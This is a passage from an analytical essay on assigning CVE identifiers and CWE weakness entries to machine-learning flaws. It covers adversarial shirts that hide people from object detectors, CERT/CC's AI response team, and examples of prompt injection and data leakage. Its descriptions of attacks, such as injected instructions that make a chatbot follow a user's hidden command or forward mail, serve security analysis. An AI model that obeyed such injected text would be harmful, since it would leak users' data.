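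Xu and colleagues printed the patterns on white shirts and filmed 24 new videos. The shirts hid their wearers from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 47%. An earlier pattern, designed for cardboard, achieved 18% and 14% on the same kind of shirt. The camera had to be fairly close and almost face-on, because success fell sharply at an angle of 30 degrees and the camera couldn't capture the pattern clearly from more than seven metres away.

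In simulation, a pattern made for one detector fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames, although a compromise pattern fooled both about half the time. This complicates CVE-tee, which Spring and colleagues treated as one identifier for two models. A developer could retrain one model without changing the other, so the counting rules would probably require two identifiers.

Xu and colleagues had not released their code or specified which copies of the detectors they used, so Spring and colleagues also had to infer which files had the flaw. They concluded that the standard downloads from two software projects, torchvision and Darknet, were vulnerable. That is plausible, since the method should work on any copy an attacker can study, but someone reporting an ordinary bug would normally name the version on which they had reproduced it.

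A CNA might reject CVE-tee today because the 2026 rule on imperfect detection techniques arguably covers a person detector in a security camera.

### The six services side by side

Incident-response teams divide vulnerability management into six services, and Spring and colleagues went through them once for algorithms and once for models.

| Service | Identifier for the algorithm | Identifier for the trained model |
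|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Academics who attack models become vulnerability finders | The same, but nearly every released model has a flaw to find |
| Report intake | Few identifiers, each covering a huge range of products | Many more identifiers, with near-copies to sort out |
| Analysis | Inventories don't list algorithms | Inventories seldom list models, though they could |
| Coordination | No owner and no list of products | A publisher, but still no list of products; researchers may share less |
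| Disclosure | Researchers publish without notice | Researchers still publish without notice |
| Response | No simple scan finds the flaw, and advice stays general | Published files are easier to trace, and advice can be specific |

Discovery would change the least. Researchers would keep attacking models as before, but would now count as vulnerability finders. Two different algorithms would get two identifiers even if they failed in the same way, and all models trained with a numbered algorithm would share its identifier. If models were numbered instead, CNAs would have to decide how long a model must exist to get an identifier, since the 2020 rules set no minimum lifetime. Developers produce many versions during training that nobody else sees, and Spring and colleagues thought some of these too short-lived to number. The YOLOv2 files in their example, however, had been available since 2016.

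Spring and colleagues wrote that, as of 2020, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its developers had defended it. If CNAs numbered models, every machine-learning system would therefore be released with identifiers already open against it. Spring and colleagues did not think this was necessarily bad, because it would make clear to machine-learning developers and security staff that using such a model where security matters takes careful thought.

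NVIDIA has since taken the opposite view, arguing that identifiers for models add noise without giving anyone something to act on. Spring and colleagues' reply is strongest for people who don't realise that a model can fail in this way, since an open identifier would at least tell them. It is weaker for someone choosing between models. Xu and colleagues found YOLOv2 consistently easier to fool than Faster R-CNN, but a buyer comparing the two would see an open identifier on each. A warning that applies to everything also tends to lose its effect, particularly on staff whose employer expects them to close every open identifier by a deadline.

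The choice matters more at intake, where analysts sort and prioritise reports. There are relatively few learning algorithms, but each can produce an enormous number of models. The inventors of Faster R-CNN released it first for MATLAB and later for Python, and other people rebuilt it in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras. Many models trained on the COCO dataset can be downloaded, and a CNA would have to decide which are similar enough to share an identifier. Most reports would probably also arrive with a critical severity score, which would cause friction if there were many of them.

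Spring and colleagues suggested that a specialised response team for open-source machine learning could take on some of this work, as such teams already do for industrial control systems. They thought prioritising would be harder to hand over.

Adding work at intake has become more of a problem since then. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that software developers were struggling with a large volume of vulnerability reports, some of them completely inaccurate. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers so far that year.

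### Inventories and scanners

An identifier helps a security team only if the team can tell whether it has the vulnerable algorithm or model. Companies already struggle to track which software libraries their products contain, and one response is the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. In 2020 such lists didn't usually mention models, let alone the algorithms behind them. Vendors might also refuse to name their algorithms, claiming that the choice is a trade secret. Spring and colleagues expected this argument to be less successful where people have a strong legal right to an explanation of automated decisions.

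Ordinary scanners rely on version numbers, so they would not find vulnerable algorithms. Spring and colleagues expected that, for at least the medium term, staff would find them by annotating their inventories by hand. They saw three possible outcomes. The identifiers might have no effect because nobody matches them to a running system. Owners might learn exactly which systems are vulnerable but be unable to do anything about it. Or, in the outcome they considered more measured, owners might discover that they had taken on more risk than they realised, and reconsider whether they need the system or should protect it better.

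Published models are easier to trace than algorithms, and tools for tracing them have improved greatly since 2020. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on a database of security scans of models on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. By April 2025, the database held 4 million scans covering 1.4 million repositories. The researchers could also trace a model with a known problem to models that others had derived from it and to open-source projects that mention it.

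But these scanners inspect stored files for dangers such as hidden code that runs when someone loads the model. A copy of YOLOv2 with nothing malicious in it would pass the scan and still fail to detect the person in the T-shirt. A search of public repositories also doesn't reach models inside closed products. An inventory of models is therefore more realistic than it looked in 2020, but detecting this kind of flaw automatically would still require attacking the model to see whether it fails.

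### Publishing without notice, and sharing less

Machine-learning researchers usually publish their attacks without telling vendors first. Spring and colleagues called this a "zero notification paradigm". They were almost certain that it would conflict with coordinated disclosure as soon as a flaw in a widely used product got an identifier on the day its discoverers posted the paper. Assigning the identifier to a model wouldn't help, because academics are under the same pressure to publish quickly. They declined to predict which practice would change.

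Researchers who want to give notice of a flaw also need someone to receive it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found no reporting mechanism at 96 of them. They also recall an earlier case in which researchers reported an attack on several commercial language systems and got little response, and most of the providers left the flaw unfixed. It is hard to blame academics for going straight to publication in these conditions, and an identifier alone would not give a company a way to receive reports.

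Spring and colleagues worried that numbering models might also make researchers less willing to share them. Researchers who release a model and promptly see it given an identifier may take this as a mark against their work. The identifier might also seem pointless, since nobody could say which lines of code to change. They could most easily avoid the embarrassment by keeping their next model private, which would leave other researchers with less to build on or test for flaws. Spring and colleagues were guessing how people would react and offered no evidence that this had happened. An identifier for gradient descent would be less likely to discourage sharing because it would not single out anyone's release.

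They were still fairly hopeful that the two communities could learn to work together. Medical device makers had also once been unfamiliar with vulnerability management, and had improved through regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration and an industry group where they could build the skills. Spring and colleagues also cited OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 over six months. That example is less convincing because OpenAI was delaying the release of its own model, whereas coordinated disclosure asks researchers to delay publishing a flaw in someone else's.

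### What the advice would say

The clearest advantage of numbering models rather than algorithms is more specific guidance on how to respond to a flaw. The operator of a camera system could keep an adversarial pattern out of view, change the sensor, filter the input, monitor the model while it runs, or make later software less dependent on its output. An identifier for gradient descent could come with little more than this general list.

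Spring and colleagues were able to suggest specific measures for CVE-tee. A site could require uniforms and have people, not software, enforce the rule. It could also switch to infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared images, because an attacker would then have to produce a pattern of heat, which is much harder than printing a shirt. An operator could carry out these measures, although they leave the model's flaw in place.

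The extra detail comes more from naming the attack than from naming the model, though. Infrared cameras would help against the shirt whichever detector the site used. A CNA would therefore have to decide how much CVE-tee covers. If it covers only one kind of shirt, a hat or a poster that fools the same model may need its own identifier, and the number of identifiers grows. If it covers every way of hiding a person from that model, the advice becomes nearly as general as it was for the algorithm.

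### How many identifiers would there be?

Spring and colleagues expected algorithm flaws to add only a small percentage to the roughly 20,000 CVE identifiers assigned in 2019. They expected models to add more, but "not more than several hundred per year". They didn't explain how they reached this figure, and it seems hard to reconcile with their discussion of intake, where they expected models to need several orders of magnitude more identifiers than algorithms.

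The most useful recent count is in Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025). Maugeri used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those describing traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and those involving adversarial attacks on AI. About 2,000 entries (1.57% of the total) were relevant to AI. About 1,340 (1.05%) described traditional vulnerabilities and about 670 (0.52%) involved adversarial attacks. The adversarial entries average very roughly 150 a year, and Maugeri found that efforts to disclose them date from 2024.

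Other counts are much higher because they include more. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, counts 201 AI-related entries in 2019 and 2,130 in 2025, out of 48,164 entries that year. But just over half of the AI entries from 2018 to 2025 concerned graphics processors and other AI hardware, mostly memory errors in the accompanying software. Such errors are serious, but they are unrelated to whether a model can recognise a person.

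EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky counted 935 vulnerabilities in AI and language-model services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. That implies fewer than 100 in the earlier quarter, at a time when Girnus and colleagues were counting more than 500 per quarter on average. Totals from different companies evidently aren't comparable.

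Studies of software built around language models also find mostly familiar bugs. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined security advisories on GitHub and found that the largest group involved injection, such as SQL injection. It found no weakness specific to language models. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) also finds that most flaws in this software are conventional, but it separates out those in which a model's output affects what the program does, and finds that their weakness types differ significantly from the rest. The two findings are compatible, since a program that runs whatever command a model produces has a familiar type of bug that can now be reached through the model's output.

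Maugeri's figure of about 150 a year is well below "several hundred", but it does little to confirm the estimate. Spring and colleagues assumed that CNAs would assign identifiers to models. In practice CNAs mostly assign them to applications, so many of Maugeri's adversarial entries probably describe a product that handles a model's inputs or outputs badly. The number of identifiers for models themselves must be smaller.

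If CNAs took the argument about open identifiers literally and numbered every released model, the estimate would be far too low. The scan database holds 1.4 million repositories, about 29 times the 48,171 CVE identifiers that Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports for 2025. The repositories accumulated over several years, and many hold models closely related to others, but one identifier for every hundred repositories would still come to 14,000.

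The figure of "several hundred" makes sense only if a model gets no number until somebody demonstrates an attack on it and files a report. About 1,900 papers on such attacks appeared between 2014 and 2020, or around 300 a year, which is the right order of magnitude.

Experience with voluntary reporting suggests that even this may be too high. The AI Vulnerability Database, a separate scheme that gives AI flaws its own identifiers, listed 13 vulnerabilities for 2022 and 27 for 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, fewer than 0.1% of which had a CVE identifier. Many of these discussions presumably concern the same problem or no real problem. Still, the number of identifiers seems to depend far more on who chooses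 to file than on how many flawed models exist.

### Two real cases

Some flaws in the behaviour of models already had CVE identifiers when Spring and colleagues presented their paper. One was CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by improving its machine-learning models. Spring and colleagues mention it as a possible instance of their second scenario. According to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019), a 3D model built to look like the phone's owner might unlock the phone through Face ID. A copy of Apple's announcement on Openwall (2019), a mailing-list archive, credits the discovery to Wish Wu of Ant-financial Light-Year Security Lab.

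To everyone else, this looked like an ordinary bug. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes it as a medium-severity authentication error, with a score of 6.8, and lists iPhone operating system versions before 13 as vulnerable. Users got the new models by installing the update and didn't need to know that a model was involved. A scanner could find vulnerable phones by their software version. Apple hasn't said how it improved the models, so an outsider can't tell whether a better replica of the owner's head would still work.

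CVE-2019-20634 concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters companies' email. The product wrote its spam scores into message headers, where an outsider could sometimes read them. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an attacker could collect enough scores to train a copy of the classifier (model extraction), study the copy, and then write malicious emails that the real classifier would score favourably (evasion). OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* includes among its references the researchers' code and their slides from DerbyCon, a security conference, in 2019. The identifier became public in March 2020.

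Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that all versions of the product were affected but disputed the flaw's severity. The classifier only looked for spam, not viruses, and most customers also used a newer engine that updated its model in real time, separately for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10. It advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses, so that attackers could not harvest scores from the bounce messages, and said customers could also remove the scores from the headers, but it didn't offer a new model. The newer engine would be hard to number because a model that changes continually for every recipient has no version to put in a record.

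MITRE, not Proofpoint, assigned the identifier. In the structured fields of the original record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the vendor, product and version are all "n/a". The product's name appears only in the description. A person could act on the description, but a scanner that relied on the structured fields would have had nothing to match.

In both cases the identifier covers a product whose security depended on a model, and neither record mentions a model file. Both identifiers are therefore narrower than CVE-tee, which would cover the YOLOv2 weights in every product that used them. The two cases show that a CNA can number a model's misbehaviour without first settling whether models in general are vulnerable, provided that a particular product has a security function and an attacker can prevent the product from performing it.

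## What has the SEI concluded from handling real AI reports?

CERT/CC handled flaws in machine learning before it had a team for them. In 2019 it published a note about Cylance's antivirus software, which used a trained model to recognise malware. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) recounts that the flaw got no CVE identifier, the number that most administrators work from. CERT/CC's public warning VU#425163, the following year, also had none.

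Spring was at CERT/CC in July 2022, when he helped organise a workshop on AI flaws and how to handle them. He had moved to CISA by the following April, when Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) published the workshop's report. That summer, the SEI decided that AI needed its own response team.

### A response team for AI

Lauren McIlvenny, the SEI's technical director of threat analysis, and Gregory Touhill, the director of its CERT Division, described the new team, AISIRT, at the RSA Conference, a security industry event, in May 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, they set it up because they saw in their data a continuous increase in attacks on AI systems and in attacks that use AI. The team started work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October, a month before the public announcement.

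Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, also connected AISIRT with President Biden's then-new executive order on AI, which called for better security response. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the team continued after that.

AISIRT has four parts: a group that responds to incidents, a set of tools for discovering vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a service that tracks current threats. The structure comes from ordinary incident-response teams. Machine-learning practitioners work alongside network engineers, database administrators and threat researchers, and the team leader must be able to explain technical findings to the people affected. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of this structure to change.

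Anyone who finds a flaw in an AI system can report it through the web form that CERT/CC already used for software. The SEI chose to handle AI reports as a new kind of case within its existing process. That choice affects which reports arrive, since people who know the form are likely to be security researchers reporting security bugs.

The team's clients also influence what it sees. The university said AISIRT would cover all kinds of AI systems, the most important being those used in critical infrastructure and defence. McIlvenny and Touhill described a narrower focus on systems that defence and national security organisations use. A team with those priorities has less reason to spend time on a chatbot that produces offensive text, for example, so its experience is a weaker guide to such flaws.

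### What the team counts as a vulnerability

McIlvenny used "vulnerabilities" to cover traditional software vulnerabilities, adversarial machine-learning weaknesses, and flaws that lead to joint cyber-AI attacks. The description of the Software Engineering Institute's September 2024 podcast with McIlvenny, *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT*, lists nearly the same three groups. An intruder who broke into a company's servers to poison its training data would presumably be carrying out a joint attack, because the break-in is conventional and the damage appears in the model.

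The first group can include serious flaws that have nothing to do with what a model has learned. The CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (April 2024) describes such a flaw in Keras, a widely used programming interface for building neural networks. Each layer of a network performs one step of the computation, and a "Lambda layer" lets developers write a step in their own Python code, which becomes part of the saved model. An attacker could add malicious code to a popular model and redistribute it. Versions of Keras before 2.13 could then run the code with the same permissions as the application that loaded the model.

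The flaw affected a range of versions of a product and received the identifier CVE-2024-3660. Nobody had to ask what a security policy means for a neural network. A model could classify every picture correctly and still install malware on the computer that loaded it. SC Media quoted a comment that the flaw was just another in a series of model injection vulnerabilities going back more than a decade. AI models provided a new way to deliver the code, since people who download a model may think of it as data rather than a program.

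CERT/CC's cases involve two kinds of flaw that the word "vulnerability" doesn't distinguish. CERT/CC gave the Keras flaw, which was in the code around a model, both a note and an identifier. It gave only notes to Cylance and VU#425163, which concerned the behaviour of models. Three cases don't establish a policy, and MITRE did assign an identifier to the Proofpoint flaw, which also involved a model that attackers could fool. The Keras case doesn't show whether the SEI had become more willing to assign identifiers to flaws in model behaviour, because CERT/CC could have assigned one to a code flaw just as easily in 2020.

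### What McIlvenny and Touhill reported

McIlvenny and Touhill presented eight lessons from the team's first months. The first was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", which could mean that security teams should handle flaws in AI, or that these flaws are the same kind as those in other software. They can't have meant the second without qualification, because another lesson was that AI systems differ from traditional IT in several interesting ways. The claim is also partly true by definition, because the team's list of AI vulnerabilities starts with traditional software vulnerabilities.

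They also reported that vulnerabilities occur throughout an AI system, from chatbots and language models to the graphics processors on which models run. The low-level programs for these chips, called kernels, can leak memory, so an attacker may be able to read sensitive information that another program left behind. If a language model was using the chip, that information could include part of someone's conversation. Examining only the model would not reveal the problem, and retraining it would not help, so the report has to go to whoever makes the chip or its software.

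The SEI also learned that the complexity of AI systems makes it harder to sort reports and work out what went wrong. *Creating an AI Security and Incident Response Team* includes a description of a talk by McIlvenny that raises the question of how to tell whether a system is misbehaving because of a design defect, data poisoning or an attack. The right response depends on the cause, since retraining on clean data helps against poisoning but not against adversarial stickers on road signs. If the model just makes occasional mistakes, there may be no attacker to look for.

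Suppose that a fleet of cars reads a million signs a day and misreads one in a thousand. That gives about 1,000 errors a day with no attacker involved, and if the errors are independent, chance alone makes the daily total vary by about

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000\times 0.001\times 0.999}\approx 32.$$

That variation would hide ten successful attacks a day. An investigator would need other evidence, such as a cluster of errors at one junction or the same sticker in several photographs. Ordinary intrusions can also be hard to find, but a web server should never run a stranger's commands, whereas developers expect a classifier to misread a sign occasionally.

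*FLARE-AI* (2026), the paper on the reporting system of that name, makes the related argument that coordinated disclosure is difficult to apply directly to AI because models are probabilistic and have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. This is too strong for some attacks. If a prompt injection makes an assistant forward private mail to a stranger, the exploitation is easy to recognise once someone finds the message. The objection is sound for misclassification, though, and the difficulty arises at the start of the process, when a coordinator has to decide whether a report describes an attack.

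McIlvenny and Touhill also said that tools for finding vulnerabilities "aren't there yet", although a discovery toolset was one of AISIRT's four parts. They recommended training the people who build AI in secure development and testing systems throughout development with a "red team", a group that plays the attacker. Both measures come from ordinary software security. Red-teaming is particularly useful for models before release, because a developer who finds a flaw at that stage can still change the training data or decide against a risky use. A coordinator who hears about the flaw later has to deal with copies already in products.

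The SEI considered cybersecurity processes mature but said they should keep evolving to support AI. That description fits CERT/CC much better than it fits the companies CERT/CC has to contact. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* found that only 16% of vendors specified which AI issues they would and would not accept. Another 39% either dismissed AI-related submissions or had no way to receive reports. AISIRT can review a report and pass it on, but it can't make a vendor regard the problem as a vulnerability.

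Touhill said that questions about AI security still greatly outnumbered answers. The questions the two speakers listed were mostly legal and organisational, such as what standard of care applies to someone who builds or uses an AI system, and what a company should do if its intellectual property leaks into one. The standard of care matters for flaws that nobody can patch. If every classifier is open to adversarial examples, a court or regulator would need to ask whether the developer took reasonable precautions, because even a careful developer's classifier would have the flaw.

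### How far the SEI's position has moved since 2020

Spring and colleagues had left open whether the CVE rules or the analysts' intuitions should change. With AISIRT, the SEI put machine-learning flaws into the ordinary process before answering that question. This was sensible, since people who find a serious flaw need somewhere to report it whether or not specialists agree on what to call it.

Allen Householder and Nathan VanHoudnos, two of the 2020 paper's four authors, later wrote *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (2024) with McIlvenny and others. *FLARE-AI* cites it as work that extends coordinated disclosure to AI, based on experience with vulnerabilities specific to machine learning. The 2024 paper thus covers the second of McIlvenny's groups as well as the familiar bugs, and its authors evidently thought that coordinators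 could learn something from the second group that they had not learned from ordinary software.

Spring took a firmer line at CISA. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, he and Lai wrote that AI is "a type of software system" and that its manufacturers must treat customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea to the end of the product's life. This avoids the problem that had troubled CERT/CC's analysts, that nobody owns gradient descent, because each product that contains a model has a manufacturer who can decide whether to put the model where attackers can reach it. But the responsible manufacturer may not be able to remove the flaw, and in 2020 Spring and his colleagues had found that it often couldn't.

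Alhajjar and colleagues argue that AI vulnerabilities, unlike those in other software, often arise from statistical learning rather than a discrete implementation mistake, which makes them harder to describe, detect and remedy. They found the greatest overall risk in training data, because poisoned data can leave a lasting weakness that spreads to every deployment of the model. The Keras flaw was an ordinary implementation mistake, so it doesn't count against their analysis. Their analysis is also compatible with the SEI's decision to use existing procedures, as long as nobody expects those procedures to lead to a patch as often as they do for other software.

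By July 2026, McIlvenny was describing identifiers as part of AISIRT's normal work. She told Carnegie Mellon University that once CERT/CC receives a report about an AI flaw, its staff can issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes to inform all affected vendors, integrators and users. She was particularly concerned about people who report a flaw to one vendor without checking whether other products have the "same structural weakness". CERT/CC had notified no vendors about VU#425163, but McIlvenny now presents contacting several vendors at once as the main thing a coordinator can offer.

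McIlvenny did not say which flaws would get an identifier and which would get only a note. The analysts who had considered VU#425163 a weakness could accept everything she said, since CERT/CC can still publish a note without an identifier. She also expects the security field to adapt. She thinks AI researchers should learn what they can from it and change it where needed, much as specialists in industrial control systems and cloud computing had to work out how their own fields related to security.

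## When is a model behaviour a weakness class, and when a specific vulnerability?

The CERT/CC analysts who objected to giving VU#425163 an identifier preferred a category, such as an entry in CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. In MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, Joe Jarzombek, who represented the Department of Homeland Security when it first sponsored CWE, explains that CVE would identify specific vulnerabilities so that people could track and fix them, while CWE would identify the underlying weaknesses so that developers could avoid repeating them.

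The same behaviour can be catalogued as a weakness class or as a specific vulnerability. For example, fooling face-recognition models with patterned spectacles is a general technique, so the models' susceptibility to it is a weakness class. If the spectacles open the front door of a particular office, that door's system has a specific vulnerability.

### Four questions to ask about a report

The CVE rules and CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability don't amount to a single test, but together they suggest four questions:

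1. Which product has the flaw, and in which version?
2. Which security policy does the behaviour break?
3. Can an attacker get the necessary input to the model?
4. Would some change fix this case without also fixing the others like it?

A report that answers all four questions describes a specific vulnerability. If nobody can answer the first and the last, the report almost certainly describes a weakness class.

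A model's version can be hard to state. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), the report of a 2022 workshop that Spring helped organise, points out that some organisations continually retrain their models on new data, so a vulnerability may exist only briefly. That makes an individual vulnerability harder to define. A range of dates can replace the version number if the vendor knows which model it was running on which day.

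The second question comes from CERT/CC's definition, and it is only useful if the policy existed, at least implicitly, before the attack.

On the third, the CVE Program adds a condition in its pilot for frontier AI researchers. Exposing the software to untrusted input counts only if the vendor supports that set-up.

The fourth question adapts the CVE counting rules. It doesn't require a fix to exist, since the CVE Program wants identifiers for unpatched flaws too. A programmer can say what a patch for a buffer overflow would have to change before anyone writes it, but in 2020 nobody could say that for gradient descent in general.

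The fourth question is also looser than NVIDIA's requirement that a problem be unique to one model. NVIDIA describes susceptibility to adversarial inputs, extraction and leakage as a property of machine-learning systems as a class. That description is fair, but a very common flaw can still be fixed separately in each case, as buffer overflows are.

### What the weakness catalogue covers

In 2020, Spring and colleagues compared CWE with a list of eleven deliberate attacks on machine learning compiled by Kumar and colleagues. They found one CWE entry on the subject and concluded that there were at least ten more to write. MITRE has since added three. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a guide to the relevant entries in CWE version 4.20 (April 2026), lists 17 weaknesses. Only four are specific to AI, and the other 13 are ordinary problems, such as command injection, that are common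 in AI products.

The entry that already existed in 2020 is CWE-1039, which MITRE added in March 2018 and renamed *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* in April 2025. It covers products that use machine learning or similar techniques to recognise images, sounds or other complex data, but don't properly handle inputs altered to cause a wrong answer. According to MITRE, a classification error can introduce a vulnerability when a product uses the classification for security-critical decisions. The general failure to handle such inputs is therefore a weakness, and whether it creates a vulnerability in a specific product depends on how that product uses the classification.

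MITRE's AI working group published CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, in July 2024. The entry describes a product that uses a generative model whose output nobody can directly control, and that doesn't adequately check this output against the product's "security, content, or privacy policy". The group published it quickly and intended to improve it later. MITRE still discourages analysts from citing it as the cause of a particular vulnerability, partly because they might use it for problems unrelated to checking output.

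In November 2024 MITRE added CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian had submitted. It covers products that put outside text into a prompt in a way that keeps the language model from distinguishing that text from the developer's instructions. MITRE's example is a small tool that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The user is supposed to type two entry numbers but adds an instruction to write a poem about a parrot in the style of a pirate, and the chatbot writes one. The developer can fix this by rejecting anything that doesn't look like an entry number. A general-purpose chatbot can't use that fix because its users need to be able to type anything.

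The newest of the four is CWE-1434, MITRE's *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters*, from September 2025. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how often a language model picks a less likely next word. If the model gives word $i$ the score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ it picks that word with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

MITRE describes a coding assistant that sometimes recommends software packages that don't exist. An attacker who guesses an invented name can publish a malicious package under it and wait for programmers to install it. If the assistant is choosing between a real name and an invented one, and the real name scores 3 higher, it picks the invented name about 5% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 12% at 1.5. At 0.2, the setting MITRE suggests, it does so roughly once in three million times. Real models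 choose among many more words, and MITRE warns that a low temperature doesn't eliminate the risk.

In the coding assistant, a high temperature helps an attacker run code on somebody's computer, but it would do no such harm in a program that writes verse. The vendor can lower it in one release, and that release would be easy to describe in a CVE record. As of version 4.18, however, MITRE knew of no clear example in CVE, and suggested that reports might describe the damage without tracing it to the setting.

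### Counting the eleven again

The table gives the closest match among the 17 weaknesses for each of the attacks that Kumar and colleagues listed.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Closest entry in version 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters an input so that the model misreads it | CWE-1039 |
| Physical adversarial example | Alters a real object, such as a road sign | CWE-1039 |
| Reprogramming | Makes a model do a task its owner didn't intend | Possibly CWE-1427 |
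| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | A consequence under CWE-1039 |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs features of the training data | A consequence under CWE-1039, at most |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by querying it | None |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data | None |
| Backdoor | Plants behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off | None |
| Malicious provider | Recovers the data that a customer used for training | None |
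| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model before the user gets it | Ordinary entries, in part |
| Software dependencies | Exploits a conventional bug in supporting software | Ordinary entries |

On a strict count, two of the eleven share a single entry specific to AI. A looser count would add reprogramming, making three. The new entries mostly deal with generative models, so they left most of the 2020 gaps unfilled. Version 5.0 of the catalogue came out in October 2026 and, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), lists 956 weaknesses in all. It also lets MITRE record the stage of AI development at which a weakness arises.

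The estimate of ten missing entries was probably too high, though, because Kumar and colleagues listed attacks rather than the weaknesses that let them succeed. If a developer accepts training data without checking where it came from, an attacker can use that one weakness both to lower the model's accuracy and to plant a backdoor. MITRE admits that it still has trouble separating AI attacks from weaknesses.

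For the catalogue's 2006 forerunner, researchers looked for patterns in more than 1,500 existing CVE entries and sorted them into about 290 types. MITRE says there may be too few real AI cases with enough detail to do the same for AI.

Few CVE records cite the new entries. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, lists 19 vulnerabilities that cite that entry, and the database lists three for CWE-1426. These counts are a poor measure of how common prompt injection is, because MITRE tells analysts to file most cases under ordinary command injection.

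### A classifier that guards a gate

VU#425163 does poorly on the four questions. It has no product or version in the usual sense, and nobody could describe a separate fix. Where the model is installed determines which policy an attacker breaks and whether the attacker can reach it.

Suppose that an office has version 3.2 of a face-recognition lock on its front door. A stranger puts on printed spectacle frames, the lock misidentifies her as an employee, and the door opens. The lock exists to enforce the rule that only staff may enter, and its camera faces the street, so anyone can present a face to it. The vendor could add a depth sensor or also require a card, without affecting other vendors' products. This is a specific vulnerability, even though its cause is the general one that CERT/CC described.

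The same vendor might use the same model to sort holiday photographs. There the spectacles would make the model put a picture in the wrong album, which breaks no security policy. In this case it makes sense to assign the identifier to the lock and not to the model file, as NVIDIA recommends. The argument is weaker if the vendor sells the model as a component for locks. Recognising the right people is then a security function that the vendor has promised, and lock makers could use an identifier to find out which version of the weights to replace.

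MITRE cites a real vulnerability of this type under CWE-1039, in a biometric authentication feature that would accept adversarial inputs and let an attacker through. But cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039* lists only three CVE records that cite the entry, and two of them have little to do with misreading a face. One is a flaw in a product called Aidex that let a logged-in user list other users' credentials. The other is CVE-2023-20071, which appears in GCVE's *CWE-1039*. It let an outsider bypass the policies that administrators had configured in several Cisco products that use Snort, an engine for inspecting network traffic. Snort mostly compares traffic with rules that people have written, so a learned model was probably not the cause. Analysts evidently recognised all three as specific vulnerabilities without having a good class for them.

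### Memorisation and one customer's records

NVIDIA attributes leaks of training data to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, and to the confidence scores that some services return with each answer. This general statement describes a weakness class because it doesn't identify anyone's data or a product that came with a promise to protect it.

Suppose, however, that an insurer trains a customer-service assistant on old claims letters, and a visitor to its website gets the assistant to reproduce one customer's address and diagnosis. The product is the version of the assistant running on the day of the leak. Every customer would expect the insurer to keep claims private, so nobody needs to invent a security policy. Any visitor can send the assistant input, and the insurer can take it offline or train a new one without the letters.

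The number of exposed customers doesn't change the number of vulnerabilities. Training without the letters would protect every customer at once, so the insurer would need one identifier. If it only blocked the name of the customer who complained, it would be treating a symptom, because the other letters would still be in the model.

The usual way to measure leakage can also hide a case like this. In a membership inference attack, researchers often measure how much better the attacker does than chance:

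$$\text{advantage}=\Pr[\text{guesses "in"}\mid\text{in}]-\Pr[\text{guesses "in"}\mid\text{not in}].$$

Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 people's records, and an attacker can identify ten of them with certainty but must guess at random for everyone else. The attacker then guesses "in" for 50.05% of the people in the training data and 50% of the people outside it, so the advantage is 0.0005. For the model in general, that is almost no leak. But if the training data came from a clinic for a single disease, the attacker has learned ten people's diagnoses.

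NVIDIA says that developers must deal with leaks at the system level, and mentions differential privacy as one way to do it. That doesn't quite fit its claim that the fault lies outside the model. Developers usually apply differential privacy during training, by limiting how much any one record can influence the parameters and adding noise. This produces a different model, which they can release as a new version.

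Many leaks have nothing to do with training. For example, a product may fetch private documents when a user asks a question and pass them to the model with the question. The vendor can then often stop the leak by changing what the product fetches or where the product can send the answer.

### Prompt injection that sends data out: EchoLeak

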